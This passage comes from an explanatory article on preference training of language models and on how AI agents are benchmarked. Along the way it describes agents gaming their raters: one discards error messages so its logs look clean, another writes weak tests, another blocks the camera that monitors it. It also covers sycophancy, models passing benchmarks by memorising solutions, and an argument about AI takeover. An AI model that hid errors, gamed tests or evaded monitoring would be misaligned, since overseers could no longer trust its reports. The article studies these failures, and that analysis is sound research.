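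Raters preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Other contractors, who had simpler instructions and saw no references, preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But the best system used best-of-n sampling rather than reinforcement learning, with the imitation-trained model making 64 attempts at each question. Raters preferred answers chosen this way to a single attempt by that model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little.

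Picking the best of 64 attempts works for web research because reading a page changes nothing, but an agent that sends emails can't send 64 versions and keep only the best one.

Nakano and colleagues also point out that their procedure rewards cherry-picking. An agent that reads ten pages and quotes the only two that agree with its answer can look the same to the rater as one that found broad agreement. They add that if the browser had allowed the model to submit forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened this behavior if the model had happened to try it. They thought the actual risk was very low because the model could only search and follow existing links.

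### When raters see only part of the run

The robot hand and the cherry-picked quotations have the same cause, since in both cases the agent influenced what the rater saw. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this mathematically. Their starting point is that raters reward what they believe happened, given what they could observe. The average score that an agent earns then splits into three parts:

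apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is the average amount by which raters overrate a run, counting runs they don't overrate as zero. The underestimate is likewise the average amount by which they underrate a run.

Suppose a working program is worth 10 to the developer and a broken one is worth 0. The rater sees only the terminal output. In her experience, when the output shows no errors, the program works nine times in ten, so she scores output without errors 9 and output with errors 0.

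One repair agent leaves error messages visible. It succeeds 70% of the time, and its failures always show up in the log. A second agent adds an instruction to its commands that discards all error messages. Since it can't read them either, it succeeds only 60% of the time, but its log is always clean.

Errors shown: 7 + 0 − 0.7 = 6.3

Errors hidden: 6 + 3.6 − 0.6 = 9

Training on these scores favours the agent that hides errors, although it repairs fewer programs. This is deceptive inflation, in which the trained agent looks better than the best available agent because raters overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. An agent could find the instruction by chance while tidying its output and keep using it because doing so raises its scores.

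Now suppose the rater learns of this trick and scores every silent log 5. A quick, silent repair that always works is worth 10 but scores only 5. Another agent spends extra time on detailed logs and demonstrations that the developer doesn't need. The delay reduces the value of its work to 8, but the rater can see that everything works and scores it 8.

Quiet repair: 10 + 0 − 5 = 5

Over-documented repair: 8 + 0 − 0 = 8

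Here training selects the second agent, which gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. This is overjustification, which is less alarming than deceptive inflation but could make agents slow and tiresome to work with.

Lang and colleagues prove that one or both of these must occur whenever training on partial observations selects a suboptimal agent. By the three-part formula, if that agent has a lower true value than the best agent but looks better, its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. The theorem applies when training fully optimizes the scores, and it doesn't establish how often that happens in practice.

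The obvious remedy is to give raters more information, as the white lines in the robot's scene did. For a repair agent, the developer would show raters the full trajectory, including the commands that silence errors, and pay them to read it. If she knows what the raters saw and what they would conclude from it, she can sometimes correct their scores afterwards. In other cases, two quite different goals would produce the same ratings, and she cannot work out from the ratings which goal the raters have.

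### Approving actions in advance

In the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that a developer could train a model by prediction and imitation, then apply reinforcement learning with human feedback to a very wide range of computer tasks. She also assumed that this method would keep working as models grew and tasks got harder, until it produced systems that could do scientific research on their own.

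Cotra made this assumption to examine its consequences. The experiments above show only that human judgement can train agents on tasks that last minutes. Today's agents also don't settle whether the assumption holds, because their developers use outcome-based training as well. Cotra's main worry, which resembles deceptive inflation, is that if people score a capable agent by how good its results look, deceiving them will sometimes earn the highest score.

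An older proposal would change the agent's goal. Paul Christiano, lead author on the robot and Atari experiments, described it in the 2014 essay *Approval-directed agents*. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It doesn't choose actions for their effect on a later score. If it were considering deleting a failing test, it would decide based on whether the developer would approve, not on whether the test report would look better.

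The overseer's judgement partly limits such an agent, but people can recognize a good move that they wouldn't have thought of, as with backflips. Christiano also suggested that the overseer could use AI assistants when deciding, so her judgement could improve along with the agents.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025). The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for everything that follows. MONA cuts this link and adds the overseer's judgement of where the step is likely to lead:

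ordinary credit for step t = r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)

MONA credit for step t = r(t) + approval(t)

Here r(t) is the immediate reward for step t, and T is the last step.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. Under ordinary training, weak tests get credit because the program later passes them, so the agent learns to write weak tests. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for writing the tests is the overseer's approval. She might give a weak test 0.2 and a thorough one 0.9, and these scores don't change if the program later passes.

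Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings, including a coding task of this kind and a grid world where an agent could block the camera that monitored it. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned the multi-step hacks. MONA prevented this without requiring the overseer to detect the hacks or use any information unavailable in ordinary training.

An agent trained with MONA can no longer discover a long-term strategy by trying it and seeing that it works. It won't learn a good first step if the overseer doesn't see the point of that step. The method also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as a persuasive but false report. The test settings were small, and those that used language models had only two steps, so the results provide little evidence about repairs that take thirty.

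Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback has raters wait for the consequences of an agent's actions, whereas MONA does without the consequences because an agent can learn to manipulate them. Which is better seems to depend on what the agent can tamper with. A shopping assistant can't change the television that arrives at the customer's house, but a coding agent may well be able to change the tests.

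### Comparing single steps of language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents often applies direct preference optimization to parts of trajectories. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, starting each time from the same agent, a small open model (8 billion parameters) that answers questions by searching the web and using other tools.

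The simplest approach pairs a successful run with a failed one and treats each as a single long reply. This does nothing to solve the credit assignment problem, since it discourages the sensible steps in the failed run along with the bad ones. Another approach has an AI judge score every step, so the judge's accuracy limits the quality of the training data.

To find the steps that decided the result, Li and colleagues start with a run in which the agent failed. At each step, a stronger model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) proposes five alternative actions, then scores these and the original action from 0 to 1. If the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the researchers substitute the alternative and let the original agent continue from there. If the agent now reaches the correct answer, the alternative becomes the preferred action and the original becomes the rejected one.

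For the repair agent, this would mean returning to the fourth step, replacing the bad edit with a better one and checking whether the agent could finish the job.

| What the agent learned from | GAIA, 103 questions | XBench-DeepSearch, 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 35.9% | 23 |
| Imitating its own successful runs | 34.9% | 20 |
| Expert's successful runs against its own failed runs | 38.9% | 22 |
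| Every step, scored by an AI judge | 38.9% | 25 |
| Steps from successful runs against steps from failed runs | 44.6% | 24 |
| Verified critical steps | 49.5% | 29 |

GAIA and XBench-DeepSearch are tests that require several steps of searching and reasoning. Training on verified steps gave the best results on both, using only 671 preference pairs. Without verification, there were 4,126 pairs, but the agent scored 43.6% on GAIA. When the researchers repeated the training over several rounds, the agent trained by comparing whole runs scored below the starting agent on the easiest GAIA questions by the third round. They attribute this to the agent unlearning good steps that appeared in failed runs.

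The tests are small, so the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. On GAIA, the top method leads the next best by five questions out of 103. Its 14-question improvement over the starting agent is more convincing.

About half of that 13.6-point gain also depended on the stronger model, because the agent scored 42.7% on GAIA when both the preferred and the rejected actions were its own. A successful second attempt also doesn't prove that the substituted step was decisive. If the agent would succeed from that point one time in five without the substitution, five attempts would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time.

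The method uses the mathematics of preference training, but a known correct answer, not a human rater, determines which action the agent should prefer. This avoids the problem of persuasive errors but limits the method to tasks where somebody can check the result.

For many tasks no such check exists, because the right result depends on the user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, give the example of planning a day in Tokyo, where one person wants museums and another wants anime shops. They train agents on complete runs with two separate rewards, one for general quality and one for how well the result fits a particular user's preferences. They convert each reward into a relative score before combining the two, so that neither outweighs the other.

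The personal reward also needs a personal baseline. Suppose one user typically gives plans 8 out of 10 and another gives 4. An excellent plan that the stricter user scores 6 would look average if it were compared with their joint average of 6. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each user, so that plan counts as a clear success. They report better personalization on three sets of tasks, one of them from a large Chinese shopping platform, with no loss of factual or logical quality. However, a model still predicts the reward for personal fit from the user's profile and past behaviour, so an agent can get a high reward for a plan that disappoints the user.

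## What preference training changes in a model's abilities

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, including how programs work and what error messages mean. Preference training can draw out abilities the model already has, damage them, or add new ones. If it mostly draws out existing abilities, it can make a capable model easier to use, but it can't do much for a model that doesn't know how to repair a program.

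One sign that training has drawn out an existing ability, rather than added a new one, is that the earlier model could already do the task occasionally. Suppose a model repairs a certain program on 5% of attempts. In 64 attempts, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it has made an existing ability more dependable. If the earlier model failed in many thousands of attempts and the trained model succeeds, training has probably added something.

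Because errors compound over a long task, training that makes a model slightly more reliable at something it can already do can seem to have added a large new ability. A model that gets the exact format of a tool command right 90% of the time will write thirty commands without an error only about 4% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each command to 99%, it will write all thirty correctly about 74% of the time, so an agent that almost never finished now usually does, even though the model has learned nothing new about programs.

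### Following instructions

InstructGPT is the classic example of preference training drawing out abilities a model already has. Raters preferred its smallest version to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at following the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-3's replies without further training, by putting worked examples in its prompt. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without the examples and 71% of the time with them. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the examples closed about half the gap, so GPT-3 already had much of the ability that raters were rewarding.

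Some of the other gains would help an agent. InstructGPT could follow instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An agent that reports on a log file also needs to stick to what the file contains. These gains came from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together.

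OpenAI tested knowledge more directly for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) by giving GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more. The score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Some of this is probably noise, since the chemistry gain amounts to seven of 60 questions.

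OpenAI concluded from multiple-choice exams that preference training doesn't substantially alter what the base model can do. That seems right for knowledge, but these exams demand very little else. Agent work is much more like writing answers, and OpenAI said it was hard to compare the base and trained models fairly on written answers because its method probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

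### Learning from worse answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests whether preference pairs can improve a model when even the preferred replies are worse than its own. The experiment used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Small models wrote the preferred replies, and even weaker ones wrote the rejected replies.

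In one version, the model that wrote the preferred replies scored 11.4 points below Tülu on average, yet training on those replies raised Tülu's average by 2.1 points. In another, Tülu gained 5.5 points on grade-school mathematics by learning to prefer the replies of a model that was worse at it. Training on the best version worked slightly better than training on Tülu's original preference data, even though the preferred replies in the original data were much better.

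Tülu can't have gained these points by copying the preferred replies. The pairs show only which direction is better, and the most natural explanation is that Tülu could already go further in that direction than either of the models it learned from. The training seems to have drawn out an ability Tülu already had, although the experiment doesn't rule out that it also learned something new.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference training on an open model that reasons at length before answering. Training Olmo further to imitate a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. The developers then used DPO to train Olmo to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers over those of a tiny model from the same family. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo's score rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on a programming test and from 57.6 to 62.7 on a mathematics competition, but fell from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval, a test of strict instruction following.

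A final stage of reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks, left the programming score at 75.2 and raised the IFEval score to 88.2. So DPO produced nearly all of the programming gain after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning produced all of the gain in instruction following.

The developers assumed that the larger model's answer in each of these pairs was better, without anyone comparing the two. The results therefore show that learning from pairs can improve reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about learning from human approval.

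Leaving out the raters also didn't prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a related Olmo 3 pipeline, which mixed pairs chosen by model size with pairs judged by GPT. Sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage and persisted through outcome-based reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs chosen by model size produced more of it than training only on the judged pairs.

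### Forgetting and overconfidence

InstructGPT also got worse at some tasks during RLHF. Its scores fell below GPT-3's on two tests of reading comprehension, one of commonsense sentence completion and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an "alignment tax". A similar decline in an agent could make it read documentation less accurately.

As a remedy, they combined the updates that raised the reward with updates that raised the probability of ordinary pre-training text. This greatly reduced the losses, and raters liked the replies just as much.

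Preference training can also worsen a model's calibration, which is a less visible loss. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing OpenAI, says that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. It also cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

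Both would be bad for an agent that has to decide whether to check its work. An agent that is 95% sure of edits that are right 70% of the time will skip tests it should have run.

Training a model for benchmark scores also encourages overconfidence, with or without human raters. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing.

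### More uniform outputs

Base models are trained to predict text, and preference training seems to make them worse at it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of two open base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with that of versions adapted by RLHF or similar methods. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

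The adapted models did worse on web pages, scientific papers, news and even conversations with chat assistants, which resemble the data used to adapt them. They still didn't catch up when the researchers trained each model further on the kind of text being tested.

The adapted models' outputs had also become more alike. Li and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. For an average prompt, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60% of an adapted model's replies. When generating text, an adapted model gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well under 70% for the base models. Even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall, the adapted models still repeated certain passages, which the researchers call anchor spans, in the same order and varied the text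 between them.

The researchers suggest that this uniformity helps a model plan. A writer gains little by preparing for later choices that are close to random. A model that can predict its own later text can set up an argument in the introduction and return to it in the conclusion. Staying close to familiar passages also makes it less likely that one odd token will disrupt the rest of the text. As evidence, they showed that a simple predictor using a model's internal activations could predict upcoming tokens more accurately for an adapted model than for a base model.

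The suggestion is plausible for long documents, but the evidence for it is weak. Repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model is planning, and the predictor reached only three tokens beyond the next one. The shared passages might simply be phrases that raters like. The researchers didn't test whether uniformity alone improved the outputs, and they tested text rather than agent tasks. An agent also faces uncertainty that it can't remove by making itself predictable. For example, a standard outline for a repair doesn't help if the error message points to a cause the outline didn't allow for.

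Uniformity also makes repeated attempts less useful. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time. The first has an even chance on every attempt at every task, so it solves about 94% of tasks within four attempts. The second always solves the same half of the tasks, so it still solves only 50% after four attempts. Sampling many answers and picking the best, as WebGPT did, would not help the second agent. Outcome-based reinforcement learning would also struggle to improve it, since this training often learns by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.

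Preference training causes only part of the narrowing in a model's outputs, because supervised fine-tuning narrows them too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracks a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue at each step. On a story-writing task with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, cut it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In another open pipeline, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. From there, DPO lowered it to 2.17, and the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT lowered it to 2.19.

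### Where developers put the preference stage

Tülu 3 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then outcome-based reinforcement learning, a sequence that became common. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert says that the DPO stage used about a million preference pairs and made the model much chattier, but also improved other skills. The reinforcement learning stage used only about 10,000 prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that this stage improved the 8-billion-parameter model on two mathematics tests and IFEval, all of which score single replies.

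*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on tasks closer to agent work. The team started from Qwen's pre-trained models to train NVIDIA's, using RLHF straight after supervised fine-tuning, then outcome-based training for instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair, in that order. The table shows the scores before and after RLHF. The 8B dual-mode model can answer with or without reasoning first.

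| Test | 8B reasoning model | 8B dual-mode model | 14B reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, judged by GPT-4 (ArenaHard) | 71.7 → 89.9 | 70.0 → 90.1 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| Strict instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 → 45.5 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 69.8 → 56.2 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 → 67.3 | 56.7 → 67.2 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.2 → 33.3 | 26.1 → 28.2 | 34.5 → 38.8 |

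The programming gains are surprising because the researchers had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. They attribute the gains to RLHF making the models less wordy and repetitive. Before reinforcement learning, small models often reasoned past the 32,000-token limit, leaving 15–20% of competition mathematics problems unfinished. RLHF gave unfinished answers low rewards. If this explanation is right, RLHF helped the models use programming ability they already had by getting them to finish, and it would help less with a model that already reasons concisely.

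RLHF also made the models a better starting point for later training. Wang and colleagues first tried training on mathematics and programming before RLHF, but found that starting from a model already trained with RLHF gave better mathematics results in far fewer steps.

The software repair gains are smaller, between 2 and 4 points, and they don't quite measure how well the model works as an agent. The tests used a fixed procedure to find the relevant files, prompt the model for a repair and check the result, so the model never chose its next action. Tool-calling scores are available only for the finished models. The 8B dual-mode model scored 64.4 and the 14B model 67.5, a little below Qwen's own finished models of the same sizes, which scored 68.1 and 70.4.

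The fall in IFEval scores would matter to a developer who tells an agent not to touch a certain file. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a reward model that scored generally pleasing answers above ones that met every stated constraint. The next training stage, which rewarded the model for following instructions in ways a program could check, raised the IFEval scores to between 81 and 90 and barely changed the software repair scores.

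NVIDIA soon changed the order. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with instruction following, followed by mixed outcome-based training that included tool use, then RLHF, then long documents, programming and software repair. Instruction training had damaged chat quality, but RLHF with their new reward model hardly affected instruction following, so it made more sense to put RLHF later. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant". *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts RLHF after all the outcome-based stages, including software engineering, to improve instruction following and the overall quality of interaction.

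Yang and colleagues give no agent scores from just before and after RLHF in their main text, but other figures suggest that RLHF made little difference to software repair. In a preliminary study, a model trained on software repair only by imitating examples solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified when working as an agent, and the finished model solved 50.2%. If the preliminary model is representative, RLHF and the outcome-based stages added little to the ability gained from imitation.

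When a model is trained in many stages, each stage can erode the gains of earlier ones. *GLM-5* (2026) describes this as a cumulative loss from training for different objectives in turn. After supervised fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning, including one for reasoning and one for general use, the model therefore goes through a final distillation stage, in which it learns from its own earlier versions.

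The model writes a reply, and an earlier version that was good at that kind of task acts as the teacher. Each token gets a reward:

reward for a token = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the teacher gives a token a 40% probability and the student gives it 20%, the reward is about 0.7, and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is about −0.7. Yang and colleagues use the same method before RLHF. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage" and reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses distillation to combine several specialist models.

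A loss measured straight after preference training therefore may not survive into the finished agent. The same is true of a gain.

### A cleaner comparison

A better experiment would compare four copies of one base model, all given the same supervised fine-tuning. One copy would get no further training, one only preference training, one only outcome-based training, and one both. The researchers would repeat the training several times and test every copy on the same agent tasks with the same harness. They would record how reliably each agent finished the tasks and whether it stayed within its instructions.

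Suppose the copy with no further training finishes 20% of tasks, the copy with only preference training 28%, the copy with only outcome-based training 45%, and the copy with both 47%. Preference training would then add 8 points on its own but only 2 on top of outcome-based training. RLHF could instead add more in combination than alone if it makes later training more effective, as Wang and colleagues found for mathematics. Because the order of the stages matters, testing the combination would require two copies, one trained in each order.

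The shared fine-tuning is harder to get right. If it includes no examples of tool use, all four agents might fail at nearly everything. If it includes too many, the agents might learn most of their ability by imitation, as seems to have happened in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, leaving little for the other methods to add.

The examples also usually come from other AI models, many of which have had preference training themselves, and a student model trained on those examples can pick up its effects. Yang and colleagues distilled three teacher models, one of them trained with RLHF, into one student, whose score on hard chat prompts rose from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps. Training the same starting model directly with RLHF raised its score only to 80.7 after 160 steps. An agent with no preference training of its own could therefore behave much like one that has had it.

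None of the studies above ran this experiment, but Yang and colleagues came close. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they trained one version with RLHF alone and another with outcome rewards for instruction following, science questions and tool use. They used both as teachers for distillation, but they don't report in the main text how either performed as an agent.

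## How the ability of agents is measured

Comparing the four copies would require a way to tell whether an agent had finished its task. A rater can compare two chat replies in a minute by reading them, but an agent leaves behind changed code, a changed database or a folder of drawings, so somebody has to inspect the work or write a program to check it.

An agent's score also depends on the harness used with the model. In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI retested models on a standard software benchmark with a better harness and different token limits. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the same models performed significantly better.

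### Tests that a program can grade

SWE-bench is the best-known version of the program repair task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem starts from an issue (a fault report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the fix is correct. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which catches changes that break working code. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

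Running tests is a much better check of the code than a rater's impression. But the tests don't check the agent's report, so an agent that describes its repair falsely gets the same score as an honest one. They also can't detect damage to parts of the code they don't cover.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that software engineers screened for fairness in 2024. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

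Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published these results in September:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37% | 56% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSWE | 72% | 68% |
| Coding Agent Index (combined) | 55 | 62 |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, also scored 62 on the combined index. Each model ran in its own company's harness, so the tie doesn't show that the models themselves are equally good.

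The τ-bench (tau-bench) family tests agents on customer service. In the set-up described in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), a language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it while using tools that read and change the company's records. The agent must also follow a written policy. For example, the simulated customer might ask to remove someone from a flight booking when the airline's policy lets customers correct passengers' details but not change the number of passengers. The grader then compares what the agent did with the expected outcome.

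These tests measure whether the agent stays within its instructions, which SWE-bench mostly leaves out. They are weaker when the right outcome is to change nothing. For example, if the airline should refuse a request, an agent that crashes at the start also leaves the database in the right state.

Koren and colleagues used two language models to examine the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, which corrects faults in earlier versions of the benchmark. The models counted about one request that broke the airline's policy for every two tasks. Fewer than half of the airline's rules were tested by such requests in three or more tasks. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would follow the other rules when a customer asked it to break them.

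OSWorld, now in version 2.0, tests computer use. The agent receives a screenshot, clicks or types, then receives the next screenshot. In the original version, each task had its own script that inspected the files or settings after the agent finished. This works well for checking whether the agent changed a document's margins, but a script that opens only that document won't detect that the agent also deleted another one.

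### Comparing agents with professionals

Much office work has no automated test, so in OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare an agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that the benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, and that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% against industry professionals. The top model later reached about 74%, counting ties as successes. The tasks take an agent many steps. In Artificial Analysis's runs, GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 60.

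In GDPval, as in preference training, people choose between two outputs, so its score is also a kind of approval rate, though from people who know the work. The score measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's, but not how bad the rest is. An agent that writes slightly better contracts than a lawyer nine times in ten, and leaves out an essential clause the tenth time, would score 90%.

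The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects, worth more than $140,000 in total, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and game development. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

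The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in late 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the improvement came from the harness, which gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

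GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the RLI, although both tests compare agents with professionals. A likely reason is that the RLI includes a lot of 3D modelling, animation and audio, and agents are still poor at operating the software for these. An agent's measured ability can thus depend more on which tasks are chosen than on how they are graded.

Even the RLI probably overstates how well agents could replace workers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that its tasks, like GDPval's, are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on these tasks to correlate with real usefulness. But for each task, someone has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the files, which is a large part of many jobs.

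### Time horizons

A percentage score means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead reports a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not by how long the agent can keep running, a misreading that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a skilled person ten hours.

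Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. METR then fits a curve with the same S-shape as the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. If h is eight hours and β is 0.7, the model fails about half of eight-hour tasks, but completes about two-thirds of four-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

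The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. This holds reasonably well for coding, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI didn't fall as human time rose. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be applied to other work.

### One success in four, or four in four

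If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then over four attempts:

At least one success = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

Four successes out of four = 0.8⁴ = 41%

Researchers usually write these as pass@4 and pass^4. Which measure matters depends on the task. A developer with good tests can run the agent four times and keep a version that passes, so her chance of success is close to 99.8%. An airline's agent gets only one attempt at each cancellation. If four customers make the same kind of request, there is a 59% chance that the agent fails at least one of them.

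The 41% figure also holds only if the agent has an 80% chance on every task. If it always solved the same 80% of tasks, both figures would be 80%. The gap between them therefore helps distinguish occasional slips from tasks the agent can't do at all. More attempts fix occasional slips, but the agent needs better training or tools to do the tasks it always fails.

A benchmark that gives each agent one attempt per task can't distinguish the two. It can estimate the average, but only roughly if it has few tasks. In one of METR's studies, an agent solved 38% of 18 software issues, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 19% to 57%.

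### Faulty tests

OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI reports that 59.4% of the problems were extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model, because of serious faults in the tests or the description.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one particular solution. In one example, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue didn't mention. An agent could fix the issue correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked things that the description didn't mention. For instance, one developer's change had fixed three issues, and the agent had to pass the tests for all three after reading about only one.

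The auditors picked problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

Some models passed tests that they could not have passed fairly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not mention, and linked it to a particular release of the software, which it had evidently learned about in training. OpenAI also tested models from Anthropic and Google, and each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The benchmark therefore measured memory as well as skill. OpenAI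 built a new set of security tests for GPT-6 Astra from recently discovered vulnerabilities to reduce this problem.

SWE-Bench Pro was little better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

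Overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions lower scores by making good agents fail, while some tests raise scores because they check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The human engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound task. Some of those passes probably came from weak tests and some from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

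Faults like these matter a lot for a claim that an agent can do 80% of software work, and for comparing top models with similar scores. They matter less for other rankings, since the models being compared face the same tests.

### When the model cheats

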